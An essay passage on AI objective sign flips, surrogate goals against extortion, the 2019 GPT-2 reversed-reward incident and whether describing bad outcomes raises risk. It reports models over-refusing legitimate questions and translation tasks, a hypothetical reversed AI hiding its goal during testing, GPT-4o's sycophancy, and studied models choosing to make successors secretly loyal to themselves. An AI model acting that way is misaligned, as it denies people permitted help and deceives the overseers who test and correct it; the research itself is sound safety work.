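Agents can also get a safe Pareto improvement by renegotiating after a failure, without adopting a new goal. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. They keep these demands but agree in advance that, if the demands clash, both will attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The takeover attempts are still a bad outcome, but neither side has to lower its demand.

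The definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will choose such a change. Oesterheld has pointed out that a change that beats the agents' default strategies may not beat every other change they could make. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that submit programs able to respond to each other's code. It gives conditions under which each agent prefers to allow renegotiation, with a result that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands. The agents must commit independently and be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. They also must not expect agents that refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against those that accept. DiGiovanni now thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally,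 so a counterpart has little to lose by being aggressive.

The 2026 agenda also makes the caravan objection more precise. An agent has *participation independence* if its demands would have been the same had the other side not taken part. It has *foreknowledge independence* if its demands would have been the same had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. A caravan with orders to resist everyone can satisfy the first condition, since it resists armed and unarmed bandits alike, but it violates the second, because a merchant who had expected armed bandits would have told it to give in. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, designers probably need to install a surrogate goal before the AI makes any other bargaining commitments, so that the AI really minds the decoy when it decides how hard to bargain.

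DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default but worries that an early mistake could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. A team that didn't trust its AI might disagree, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied.

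The agenda also includes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, advising AI companies, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it was building a benchmark for such reasoning, but that very limited staff capacity was hindering the work.

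### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend the same amount hurting the user.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which people then checked twice and often corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours, and in the decoy version it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model must recommend either giving in or refusing.

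Some models were inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial because a model that refuses everything already treats both threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt telling the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones.

They then compared four ways of adding the decoy:

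- **Prompting.** The model gets an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to give the same responses to decoy threats as to ordinary threats.
- **Three steps.** The model checks whether a text contains a decoy threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat in a separate conversation, and then responds to the rewritten version in another.
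- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This works the same way, but uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. In the last step, the model sees only what looks like an ordinary threat.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to the decoy threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They scored the match by the squared difference between the two rates, so rates of 60% and 50% would give 0.1² = 0.01. Small samples inflate this figure on average. Two identical models that each give in half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so a very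 good match can score slightly below zero.

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the approximate change in how often the model acted to save money that might burn when nobody was making a threat. It comes from a separate set of 1,216 situations, such as a bush fire near a house full of cash.

| Method | Match between decoy and ordinary threats | Change when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
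| Prompt, model answers immediately | Much worse | Over 10% |
| Prompt, model reasons in writing first | Much worse | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, but the simple prompt changed them. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not hurt GPT-4's scores. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, because a model that detects no decoy threat answers as usual.

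The ranking of the two best methods is less certain than it appears. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and tested it on the 32 scenarios they had not used for training. With the three-step method, the same model refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced valid results. The models are also old, with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions dating from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, or be more reluctant to treat a harmless threat as a serious one.

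Still, the results are good evidence that designers can make a language model respond to a decoy threat as it would to a real one, without much effect on its other behaviour. This is the central requirement for a surrogate goal, which a plain instruction did not meet. The scenarios made the task easier than it might be in practice, because every decoy threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart and the model had only two possible responses. If the restaurant owner could also run advertisements to counter the rumours, for example, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money is.

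No threateners took part, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would believe in the decoy and choose to threaten it. The researchers also did not corrupt a model's objective to see whether it would try to burn money instead of harming its user. The models had no opportunity to rewrite themselves or the code around them, so the experiment provides no evidence on Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would delete its decoy.

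## Preventing the error instead, and how likely an inverted objective is

Merged labels and decoys are both meant to make the outcome less terrible if an AI's objective flips. Preventing the flip might be simpler. A sign error is an ordinary bug, and programmers have decades of practice at catching those. Both remedies also have drawbacks when nothing goes wrong. For example, an AI with merged labels would risk torment to avoid extinction, and a decoy can distract an AI that works perfectly. If easy checks make a flip unlikely enough, a team has little reason to accept these drawbacks.

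A complete flip is also one of the easiest mistakes to detect. It reverses every comparison, so a single comparison with a known answer exposes it. For example, a team could check whether the objective scores a cheeseburger above no cheeseburger. V would pass this test and −V would fail it, and the team would not have to describe torment to run it. A slightly wrong idea of happiness is much harder to detect, because it could pass thousands of such tests.

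### Ordinary safeguards

Bit flips caused by cosmic rays are the simplest case. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware find and repair a flipped bit. Storing three copies of a sign and using the majority value has a similar effect. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance that at least two flip is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. In *Open & Welcome Thread—August 2020* (2020), a LessWrong discussion, one participant expected any serious project to have error-correcting memory, spare copies on several disks, and checksums, short numbers used to detect whether a file has changed.

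None of this helps if a programmer writes the wrong sign, because the memory then preserves the mistake. Tomasik, in an essay on Reducing Suffering, remembers getting college physics problems right except for a minus sign. A similar mistake can happen in machine learning, where programs usually minimise a "loss", for which lower numbers are better, the reverse of a utility function. Both turn an outcome into a number, so code will often accept one in place of the other. Programmers can reduce this risk by defining them as different types, so that the software rejects a swap.

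People make similar errors in plain language. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. As Tomasik points out, a gibberish reply would have done no harm. This one was dangerous because it was correct apart from one reversed word.

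Tomasik suggests having independent teams specify the objective. Suppose each of two teams gets the sign wrong one time in a hundred, and the AI runs only if their versions agree. If the mistakes are independent, both teams are wrong one time in ten thousand. But if a tenth of each team's mistakes come from a shared software library, both are wrong about one time in a thousand. The comparison also has to cover the code that uses the objective, since an optimiser that minimises the score will reverse a correct V.

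The last safeguard is to stop a bad training run. Software could halt training automatically when people's ratings of the AI's output fall, and staff could have the authority to halt it themselves. This works only if somebody is watching and the error shows in the AI's behavior before the AI is capable enough to resist.

### Most sign errors miss the worst outcome

A large AI system contains many signs, and reversing most of them would not produce −V. Dach, a LessWrong user, illustrates this in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies* with the way a forum sorts comments. Suppose the forum scores each comment by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and puts the highest score first. The table shows how two different sign errors affect three invented comments.

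| Comment | Upvotes | Downvotes | Normal score | Score if upvotes count negatively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 10 | 1 | 9 | −11 |
| Ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unpopular | 1 | 10 | −9 | −11 |

If an error reverses the sorting order, the unpopular comment comes first, which corresponds to a fate worse than extinction. If the error reverses only the effect of an upvote, the ignored comment comes first. Dach compares this to the paperclip outcome, because the system is just doing something odd rather than minimising what it was meant to maximise.

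Dach gives two examples closer to AI. Developers often give a learning system a bonus for trying new strategies, since it might otherwise settle for a poor one. If the sign of this bonus flips, the system avoids anything new and may never become capable of much. In the second example, an AI learns a model of human values, and some code discourages it from ending that learning too early. If the effect of that code is reversed, the AI freezes a half-finished model and pursues whatever the model rates highly, which probably kills everyone.

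Dach concluded that only a literal flip of the objective, or of the updates to the model of values, was likely to cause the worst outcomes. Such a flip could happen in only a few places, and engineers could give each one special attention. Dach wanted the protection to hold even if several researchers on the project were trying to sabotage it, but did not predict that future teams would meet this standard.

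This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it does not make the remaining errors harmless. If 2 of a system's 100 important signs could produce −V, a randomly placed error has a 2% chance of hitting one of them. Testing could raise that share among the errors that remain, because a team will quickly notice a system that does nothing or produces nonsense. An error that leaves the system competent is more likely to go unnoticed, unless the team also tests the objective's sign.

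### The GPT-2 incident

A sign flip at OpenAI once left a system competent. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue snippets of fiction in a positive and happy tone. People read a snippet with four possible continuations and chose the best one. A reward model learned from these choices to give each continuation a rating, r. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations with higher ratings.

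A model that pursues ratings alone stops writing sensible English. In a test of this, one version of the model produced phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability of a continuation under the model in training, ρ is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the output of the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge.

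The bug came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. It flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not give the faulty formula, but they say that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. This makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of R, because training would then maximise −r + βKL and reward the model for departing from ordinary language. The second flip cancels the first one in the penalty, leaving −r − βKL. The model therefore stays close to natural English but is trained to produce text that would get the lowest ratings.

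The table shows the effect with invented numbers and β = 0.1.

| What the model writes | r | KL | Intended: r − 0.1KL | Whole reward flipped: −r + 0.1KL | Reward and penalty flipped: −r − 0.1KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, natural text | +3 | 10 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Sexually explicit, natural text | −3 | 10 | −4 | +4 | +2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 100 | −10 | +10 | −10 |

The highest score in each column shows what training favours. One flip gives gibberish, and the second makes explicit text the best option.

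The text was explicit because the people choosing continuations had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if its tone was positive. The reversed model quickly learned to write only such content, even when the snippet was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem afterwards. They called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

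OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and proposes a remedy based on Toyota's "Andon cord", which a factory worker can pull to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any of the people rating the text, called labellers, stop the training. This proposal suggests that the labellers were seeing the model's output during the run, as they did in some of the project's other experiments. If so, their honest ratings could have made the output worse by making the reward model more accurate about what people disliked.

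Popular versions of the story are simpler. The EA Forum user Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, blames one researcher's typo and a single minus sign. The actual bug involved two flips, but one would have been enough in a different place. If an error had reversed only r, before the code subtracted the penalty, training would have maximised −r − βKL, exactly as in the last column. It is therefore not very reassuring that this bug needed two flips. (A decoy has the same weakness when an error reverses V but not W.)

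The incident also weakens an argument that inverted objectives are almost impossible. A participant in a 2020 LessWrong exchange argued that an AI could minimise human values only if it had a correct description of them, so everything about it would have to be nearly perfect except for one bit. The GPT-2 objective was far from perfect, since two labellers choosing the happiest of four continuations agreed only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The reversed model still produced the kind of text its designers had ranked lowest, so a rough objective can be accurate about its extremes.

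On the other hand, the worst output in the GPT-2 incident was a short passage of text, which the model could already write. Creating a universe of torment would require far more ability and a much better understanding of what people find terrible. Tomasik suggests that the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research increases, because it takes some research to point an AI at human values at all, and perfect research would prevent the miss. Nobody knows where the peak is, so we can't tell from the incident whether better descriptions of V currently make the worst outcomes more or less likely.

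In an experiment published in 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company deliberately reversed part of their software's objective, so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the software had found one of the most potent known chemical weapons and many other molecules that it predicted to be deadlier. The rest of the software worked as before, and its ability to recognise poisons was just as useful for designing them as for avoiding them.

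### Errors that get past the checks

Anirandis asked on LessWrong whether the GPT-2 incident meant that a bug could plausibly cause a fate worse than extinction. Dach pointed out that the GPT-2 bug would have been easy to catch, because anyone who read a few samples could have seen that something was wrong. Anirandis came to think that such an obvious error would probably be caught before an AI's release, but became more worried about errors that happen afterwards.

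One such error, which Anirandis credits to the writer Gwern, involves a system that keeps learning while people use it. A programmer reverses the meaning of a yes-or-no value in a database, so that "yes" now means "bad", but does not update every program that reads it. The learning system then starts pursuing the opposite of its target, even though its own code has not changed, its memory works, and it passed every test before release. A team could still catch the error by repeating the cheeseburger test after every change, as long as the test used the same database as the learning system.

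Dach doubted that such examples applied to an advanced AI, and argued that a team that has to change such an AI after turning it on has already lost. That standard seems too strict. Developers regularly update their AI systems after release, and a team that is unsure of its work has particular reason to want to be able to do so.

A participant in the *Open & Welcome Thread—August 2020* gave a more general reason for doubt. Many organisations have careful developers, automated tests and tools for catching errors, but all of these sometimes fail. Disasters happen when they fail together, which is more common in complex systems than it sounds. The participant added that an error can do its damage quickly, recalling that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained in about two hours. Anirandis replied that people would watch a system this important around the clock, and that a complete reversal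 should be easier to notice than the errors behind most disasters.

A more recent reward error did get past OpenAI's checks. In a lecture on training with human feedback, Lambert describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward overpowered the main ones. The new version did well on standard benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

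This was not a sign flip, and a full reversal would probably have failed the same checks, because users would be unlikely to prefer a model trained to displease them. But OpenAI had not measured the behaviour that went wrong, and a flip confined to one part of an objective could pass checks in a similar way. For example, it could reverse how a model treats suffering while leaving its coding and conversation unchanged. The best-documented accidental reversal is still the one from 2019.

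A sufficiently capable AI could also defeat the checks by hiding its goal. A participant in the August 2020 thread imagined a reversed AI that recognises a test environment, works out that its judges would not like its real goal, and behaves well until it is released. The participant jokingly added that a reported finding that AI aligns itself whatever the sign of its utility function would then be very bad news.

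### The 2020 estimates

Participants in the discussion that Anirandis started gave numerical estimates of the risk. One put the probability at under one in a million that a system trained from scratch on the negative of its intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed a problem. This participant had made the same mistake many times, and the system had failed to learn at all, which the participant thought was the most likely result. The participant would have given a lower estimate but distrusted extremely small probabilities in general.

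Another participant said that this argument had lowered their credence by about a factor of ten. They had no exact figure in mind but thought they would have started at around 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, which would make the new figure about 1 in 30,000. They still worried that an important AI might learn faster than expected, that the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or that the system might never go through a stage of being misaligned but too stupid to be dangerous.

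The two figures are further apart than they look. The first is conditional on the sign error having happened, while the second seems to cover the whole chain of events. If one project in a hundred makes such an error, the first participant's overall figure falls below 1 in 100 million, which is more than 3,000 times lower than 1 in 30,000. The first figure also counts extinction, so the probability of something worse should be lower still. Each figure is one person's judgement about systems that did not exist.

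Most of the disagreement is about whether an AI learns its goal together with its abilities or receives the goal when it is already capable. When the two develop together, a reversed goal usually prevents the abilities from developing. A chess program trained from scratch to lose can learn to give away its pieces without ever becoming good at chess. If a reversed AI did keep improving, it would still be incompetent at first, and people could switch it off then. Another participant noted that even the skills needed for deception take time to train.

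This protection disappears if designers first build a very capable AI and then insert a goal that it takes literally. The AI would then pursue a reversed goal with its full ability from the start. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure agreed that a sign error could be serious in such a system, but strongly doubted that anyone would build advanced AI that way. If they did, the participant added, the main worry should be that nobody could specify the right goal, and a sign flip is one special case of that problem.

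GPT-2 falls between these two cases. It learned to write before Ziegler and colleagues rewarded it for happy text, so the reversed reward did not have to teach it English. The KL penalty preserved what it already knew. A system that knew nothing would probably have learned little from the same reward. Developers still generally train large language models to predict text before shaping their behaviour, so the argument about starting from nothing is less reassuring than the one-in-a-million figure suggests.

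However, training changed GPT-2's behaviour gradually, and people could have inspected the output at any point. The same should be true of a much more capable model, even one that already knows how to deceive people, because it has no reason to hide a goal it has not yet acquired. The danger depends on how far training can go towards −V before somebody looks, and on whether the model is willing and able to hide the change by then. People would get no such warning of a flip after training, such as a reversed sign in a separate objective that a finished AI consults.

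### Whether such small chances matter

The participant with the lower estimate also objected to acting on it. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over $5. However unlikely this is, the stranger can threaten enough people to make paying look worthwhile. Most people think this reasoning is flawed. The participant would put the chance that the stranger was telling the truth at about one in a million, because it is hard to make a million similar statements and be wrong only once, but would still refuse to pay.

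One reply was that worry about sign flips has a better basis than worry about Pascal's mugging, because a sign flip has already happened at a major AI company, while nobody has seen a mugger turn out to be God. The person who replied thought that greater care in future might lower the probability by only a factor of ten. The GPT-2 incident supports a fairly high estimate for the error itself. It is much weaker evidence about the later steps, in which nobody stops a reversed AI and it becomes powerful enough to create a universe of torment.

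A different reply was that the mugger is a misleading comparison. People refuse to pay partly because paying would encourage more threats, and a software bug does not respond to incentives. The sceptic answered that they would also reject an argument based on infinite rewards in heaven and infinite punishment in hell, even if the person making it sincerely believed it and wanted nothing from them. This is a fair answer, since the problem of tiny probabilities and huge stakes remains when nobody is making a threat. (Extortion of an AI, Yudkowsky's other reason for separation, does involve such incentives.)

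The strength of the objection depends on how much effort a safeguard takes. Suppose the chance of a flip that leads to torment is one in a million, and an extra hour of checking the code would halve it. With the toy scores of +100 for flourishing and −1000 for torment, the hour raises the expected score by 1100 × 0.0000005 = 0.00055 points. If flourishing means good lives for ten billion people, that gain is equivalent to 55,000 good lives, so a team can justify the hour without believing in astronomical stakes.

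Separation can require much greater sacrifices, and a large one makes sense only to someone who gives torment an extremely low score. That person's decision depends on multiplying a very small, uncertain probability by a very large number, and the objection is to this kind of reasoning.

Even easy checks need the cooperation of the people who write the code. The sceptic expected that a campaign about sign flips would mostly convince machine learning researchers that worries about AI were crazy, and that this harm would outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. The worried participant agreed that the approach would have to be subtle and respectable, but still thought this was a vastly easier problem than alignment as a whole. Dach thought the main benefit of working on it might be psychological, because people less afraid of the worst outcomes could think more clearly about preventing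 extinction.

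## Whether describing the worst outcomes makes them more likely

To forbid something, designers usually have to identify it to the system. Yudkowsky thinks this can create the danger it is meant to prevent, because identifying a bad outcome to a system moves its design closer to one that would cause that outcome. He calls this problem "shalt-not backfire". The closeness of an objective V and its negation −V is a special case.

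A description of torment does harm only if some further error or some other agent puts it to the wrong use. It is like a note left for a house-sitter about which drawer to avoid because it has jewellery in it. The note is harmless while only the house-sitter reads it, but a burglar who finds it knows where to look. How easily the description could be misused depends on where in the system it is.

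### The objective, the labels and the AI's knowledge

In the toy table, the objective itself describes the worst outcome by scoring torment at −1000. A single reversed sign would make torment the AI's goal. Even without an error, someone could threaten the AI with causing torment, because an AI that works perfectly already cares about that outcome.

Training labels can also describe the worst outcomes. Suppose people rate harms from 1 to 10, with torture at 10. If a model trained on these ratings supplies the AI's objective, as the reward model did for GPT-2, one reversed sign is again enough to make the AI pursue torture. The danger is smaller if the AI uses the ratings only to decide which harms to report to its operators, because it would have to start pursuing those harms instead of reporting them.

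Leaving the worst examples out of the labels may not help much. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objected that learning what people value also teaches an AI what they disvalue. The AI could then extend what it learns about mild pain to torture.

Finally, the description can be part of what the AI knows about the world. An AI that has learned from medical textbooks knows that patients consider some conditions worse than death, even if its only job is to design vaccines. It would pursue those conditions only if its objective came to depend on this knowledge and did so with the wrong sign. If these two errors are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance, the chance of both is one in a million.

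But designers might take the first of those steps on purpose. The instruction "do what people want" doesn't mention torment, but it makes the AI's choices depend on everything the AI knows about human wishes. A sign error is then the only further step needed. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains near misses similarly. Training that almost succeeds makes suffering "a highly relevant factor" in the AI's decisions, and a small mistake can then make it count in the wrong direction. On this account, the hazard comes mainly from making the AI care about suffering, and knowledge is dangerous only if something connects it to the AI's goals.

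### Descriptions in training text

With language models, describing bad behaviour may cause it more directly, without any sign error. A model that learns to predict text also learns how the characters in that text behave. If most AIs in the text deceive people and resist shutdown, the model may behave like them when its prompt describes it as an AI assistant.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor AI loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written documents to match some of the scenarios and deliberately wrote none for the others.

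| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

This gives shalt-not backfire only weak support. The filter removed both favourable and unfavourable discussion of AI, so the lower rates in that row may not be due to removing bad examples. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by six percentage points on scenarios that matched the documents and had no effect on the rest. After further training in helpful and safe behaviour, the model trained with those documents was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

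The documents about aligned AIs are stronger evidence on the other side. They also discussed the misaligned option when explaining why the AI had avoided it. The training text therefore contained more descriptions of misbehaviour than ordinary web text does, yet the model misbehaved far less. The behaviour of the AIs in the text seems to have mattered much more than whether the text mentioned a bad option. However, the scenarios covered topics such as deception and power, and the researchers did not reverse any objective, so the experiment tests imitation and not sign flips.

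In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that including some toxic text in training can make a model's toxicity easier to correct. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean text plus posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. As the share of 4chan posts rose, the models wrote more toxic text but became better at recognising toxicity. The researchers then located directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to toxicity, and pushed the activity away from toxicity while the models were writing. With a strong enough push, models trained on some toxic text wrote less toxic text than models trained on none, although too much toxic text in training undid the benefit.

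Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few examples of toxicity tends to mix it up with unrelated features, so steering the model away from toxicity also damages other abilities. More examples give toxicity a clearer, separate direction. This is a good argument for describing bad outcomes, but reversing the steering would presumably make the model very toxic, and the clearer direction would help with that too. The researchers did not test reversed steering.

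### Better values, worse failures

The more precisely people specify V, the more exactly an AI whose objective has been negated can find V's minimum, as Tomasik points out in the essay on near misses at Reducing Suffering.

Precision can still be worthwhile, since it also improves the outcome when the AI works. Suppose a crude version of V leads to a future worth +50, or −200 if the sign flips, while a precise version leads to +100 or −1000. Precision gains 50 points if the AI works and loses 800 if the sign flips. If p is the probability of a flip, precision is worthwhile when 50(1 − p) is greater than 800p, or when p is below 1/17 (about 6%). If the precise version instead leads to −1,000,000 after a flip, p has to be below about one in 20,000.

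Better values can also make milder failures worse. Tomasik discusses an AI that fills the universe with creatures it wrongly believes to be happy. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Suppose animal advocates persuade the builders to include cows in its objective. If the AI then fills the universe with miserable cows instead of miserable humans, the result is worse by the advocates' own values if they think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a human.

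Even without AI, concern for animals can lead to harm. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to release them, which gives hunters a reason to trap more, and sometimes to catch the released ones again. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals currently prevents more suffering than it causes, but thinks this might not be true in futuristic near misses.

### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik's conclusion that concern for suffering does net harm once the chance of a sign flip exceeds one in a million depends on several assumptions, which are easier to examine in a formula. Let 1 be the largest amount of suffering the future could contain, and define:

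- d: the amount it will contain by default
- r: the share of d that a working AI removes because of the added concern
- s: the amount a flipped AI creates if it has the concern
- s₀: the amount a flipped AI creates if it lacks the concern

Adding the concern removes rd units of suffering if the AI works and adds s − s₀ units if its sign flips. The two balance when (1 − p)rd = p(s − s₀), so the break-even probability is

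p = rd / (rd + s − s₀)

Tomasik assumes that d is one millionth. The simple calculation also assumes that a working AI removes all of this suffering (r = 1), that a flipped AI with the concern creates as much suffering as possible (s = 1), and that a flipped AI without it leaves the default unchanged (s₀ = d). The formula then gives exactly one in a million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

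| Assumption | Break-even chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The default is a thousandth of the maximum, not a millionth | 1 in 1000 |
| A working AI removes only half of the default suffering | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| A flipped AI with the concern reaches only 1% of the maximum | 1 in 10,000 |
| A flipped AI without the concern already reaches 90% of the maximum | 1 in 100,000 |

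The default is especially hard to estimate. Sotala and Gloor give several reasons why it might be high even if no AI has its sign flipped. Competition might fill the future with digital workers who are more productive when they are anxious or unhappy. People who enjoy cruelty might be able to torture victims indefinitely, and games might contain huge numbers of conscious characters for players to kill. Even a 1% chance of a future with a tenth of the maximum possible suffering would raise the expected default to a thousandth of that maximum.

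The last row describes an AI that already has most of V. Ordinary human values include a strong dislike of torture, so this AI would be terrible if flipped even without an explicit concern for suffering, and adding one makes the flipped AI only somewhat worse. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against adding the concern to an AI that would otherwise be indifferent to people.

It also leaves out happiness. Suppose someone thinks the best future is as good as the worst is bad, and the future would be worth about zero if they didn't give an AI all of V. For that person, giving the AI all of V is better in expectation if the probability of a flip is below one half. Tomasik notes that alignment has major upsides for many value systems because positive values such as happiness would otherwise go unpursued.

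Even someone who accepts all of Tomasik's assumptions needs to know how likely a flip is. The two estimates from the 2020 LessWrong discussion fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the calculation doesn't determine whether to add the concern.

### Near-miss risk and alignment research

Tomasik compares near-miss risk, which rises and then falls as alignment research increases, to the Laffer curve in economics. On that curve, tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and highest somewhere in between.

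The formula a(1 − a) has this shape, where a is the quality of the research, from 0 to 1. One can read a as the chance that the AI's goals involve human values at all, and 1 − a as the chance that those goals contain a serious flaw. Improving the research from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the near-miss risk from 0.16 to 0.21, while improving it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the risk from 0.21 to 0.16. The formula is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real curve.

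Tomasik also questions how much the curve shows about suffering in general, because it covers only near misses. Many near-miss AIs might misunderstand what a conscious mind is and so create far fewer minds than an aligned AI would, and perhaps less suffering. But a flipped AI, or something close to it, could be so devastating that near misses are the most dangerous category even if such AIs are very unlikely. Tomasik doesn't have a firm opinion.

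Another problem with the curve is that it treats alignment research as a single quantity. Better methods for learning V might move a team towards the peak, but a test that catches reversed signs lowers the risk wherever the team is on the curve. Tomasik similarly suggests that people worried about near misses should support research on avoiding them, including separation, instead of trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

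DiGiovanni similarly thinks general alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. It would make an uncontrolled AI, which might run suffering simulations or start destructive wars, less likely. But alignment work could also raise the risk of a near miss, help malevolent people control a powerful AI, or produce an AI that spreads conscious life without preventing its suffering.

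### The case for explicit description

An AI cannot deliberately avoid something it cannot recognise. Yudkowsky's impact-avoiding AI can avoid causing torment without recognising it, but it would not notice that torment was especially urgent if somebody else were causing it. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost any suffering outcome if it became the world's highest decision-making power, and that an aligned one should try. It could hardly do so without a description of such outcomes.

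Yudkowsky's advice is for early Task AGIs, which should not be governing the world anyway, so people could postpone the description until they have more reliable systems. How long they can wait depends on whether anyone else might cause the worst outcomes first.

Sotala and Gloor also suggest a more modest use for describing bad outcomes. Aligning an AI with complex human values may require getting many details right, but they think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that merely avoids creating a future with negative value. Designers could include such a goal as a fallback that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety criteria. The fallback still has to be far from its own negation. A fallback of "reduce suffering" is vulnerable both to a sign flip and to extortion, which Sotala and Gloor warn about. They also propose a fail-safe objective of buying time to solve alignment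 properly, which does not require a description of suffering.

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) gives the most detailed proposal for explicitly describing outcomes to avoid. Negative rights protect people from interference, such as killing, torture or damage to their property. An international convention would list the protected rights, and a body similar to a court would decide which behaviour violates them. The AI would learn to predict those decisions and reject plans that were likely to break the rules.

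In the simplest version, the AI classifies each plan as permitted or not. Bajgar and Horenovsky refine this into a graded penalty, which they subtract from the reward for the AI's main task. A risk to somebody's little finger carries a smaller penalty than an equal risk to somebody's life. The AI blocks plans above a certain level of risk, and the riskier a remaining plan is, the less likely the AI is to choose it.

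For this to work, the penalties have to outweigh anything the AI could gain from its task. Suppose the AI can earn at most 100 points from the task, and the designers will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a serious violation. The penalty then has to be 100 million points, since a millionth of that is 100. If the penalty's sign flips, the same violation earns 100 million points, and the original task has almost no influence on what the AI does.

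The graded scale would also give a flipped AI a reason to choose the violations with the heaviest penalties. International law treats the right not to be tortured as absolute, so a scale based on it would presumably give torture one of the heaviest. With a yes-or-no classification, a flipped AI would get the same reward for stealing a pencil as for torture. This makes the yes-or-no version much safer after a flip, for the same reason that merged labels are. But it is worse when the AI works as intended, because a self-driving car that cannot grade harms has no reason to prefer scratching a parked car to hitting a child.

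### Incomplete descriptions

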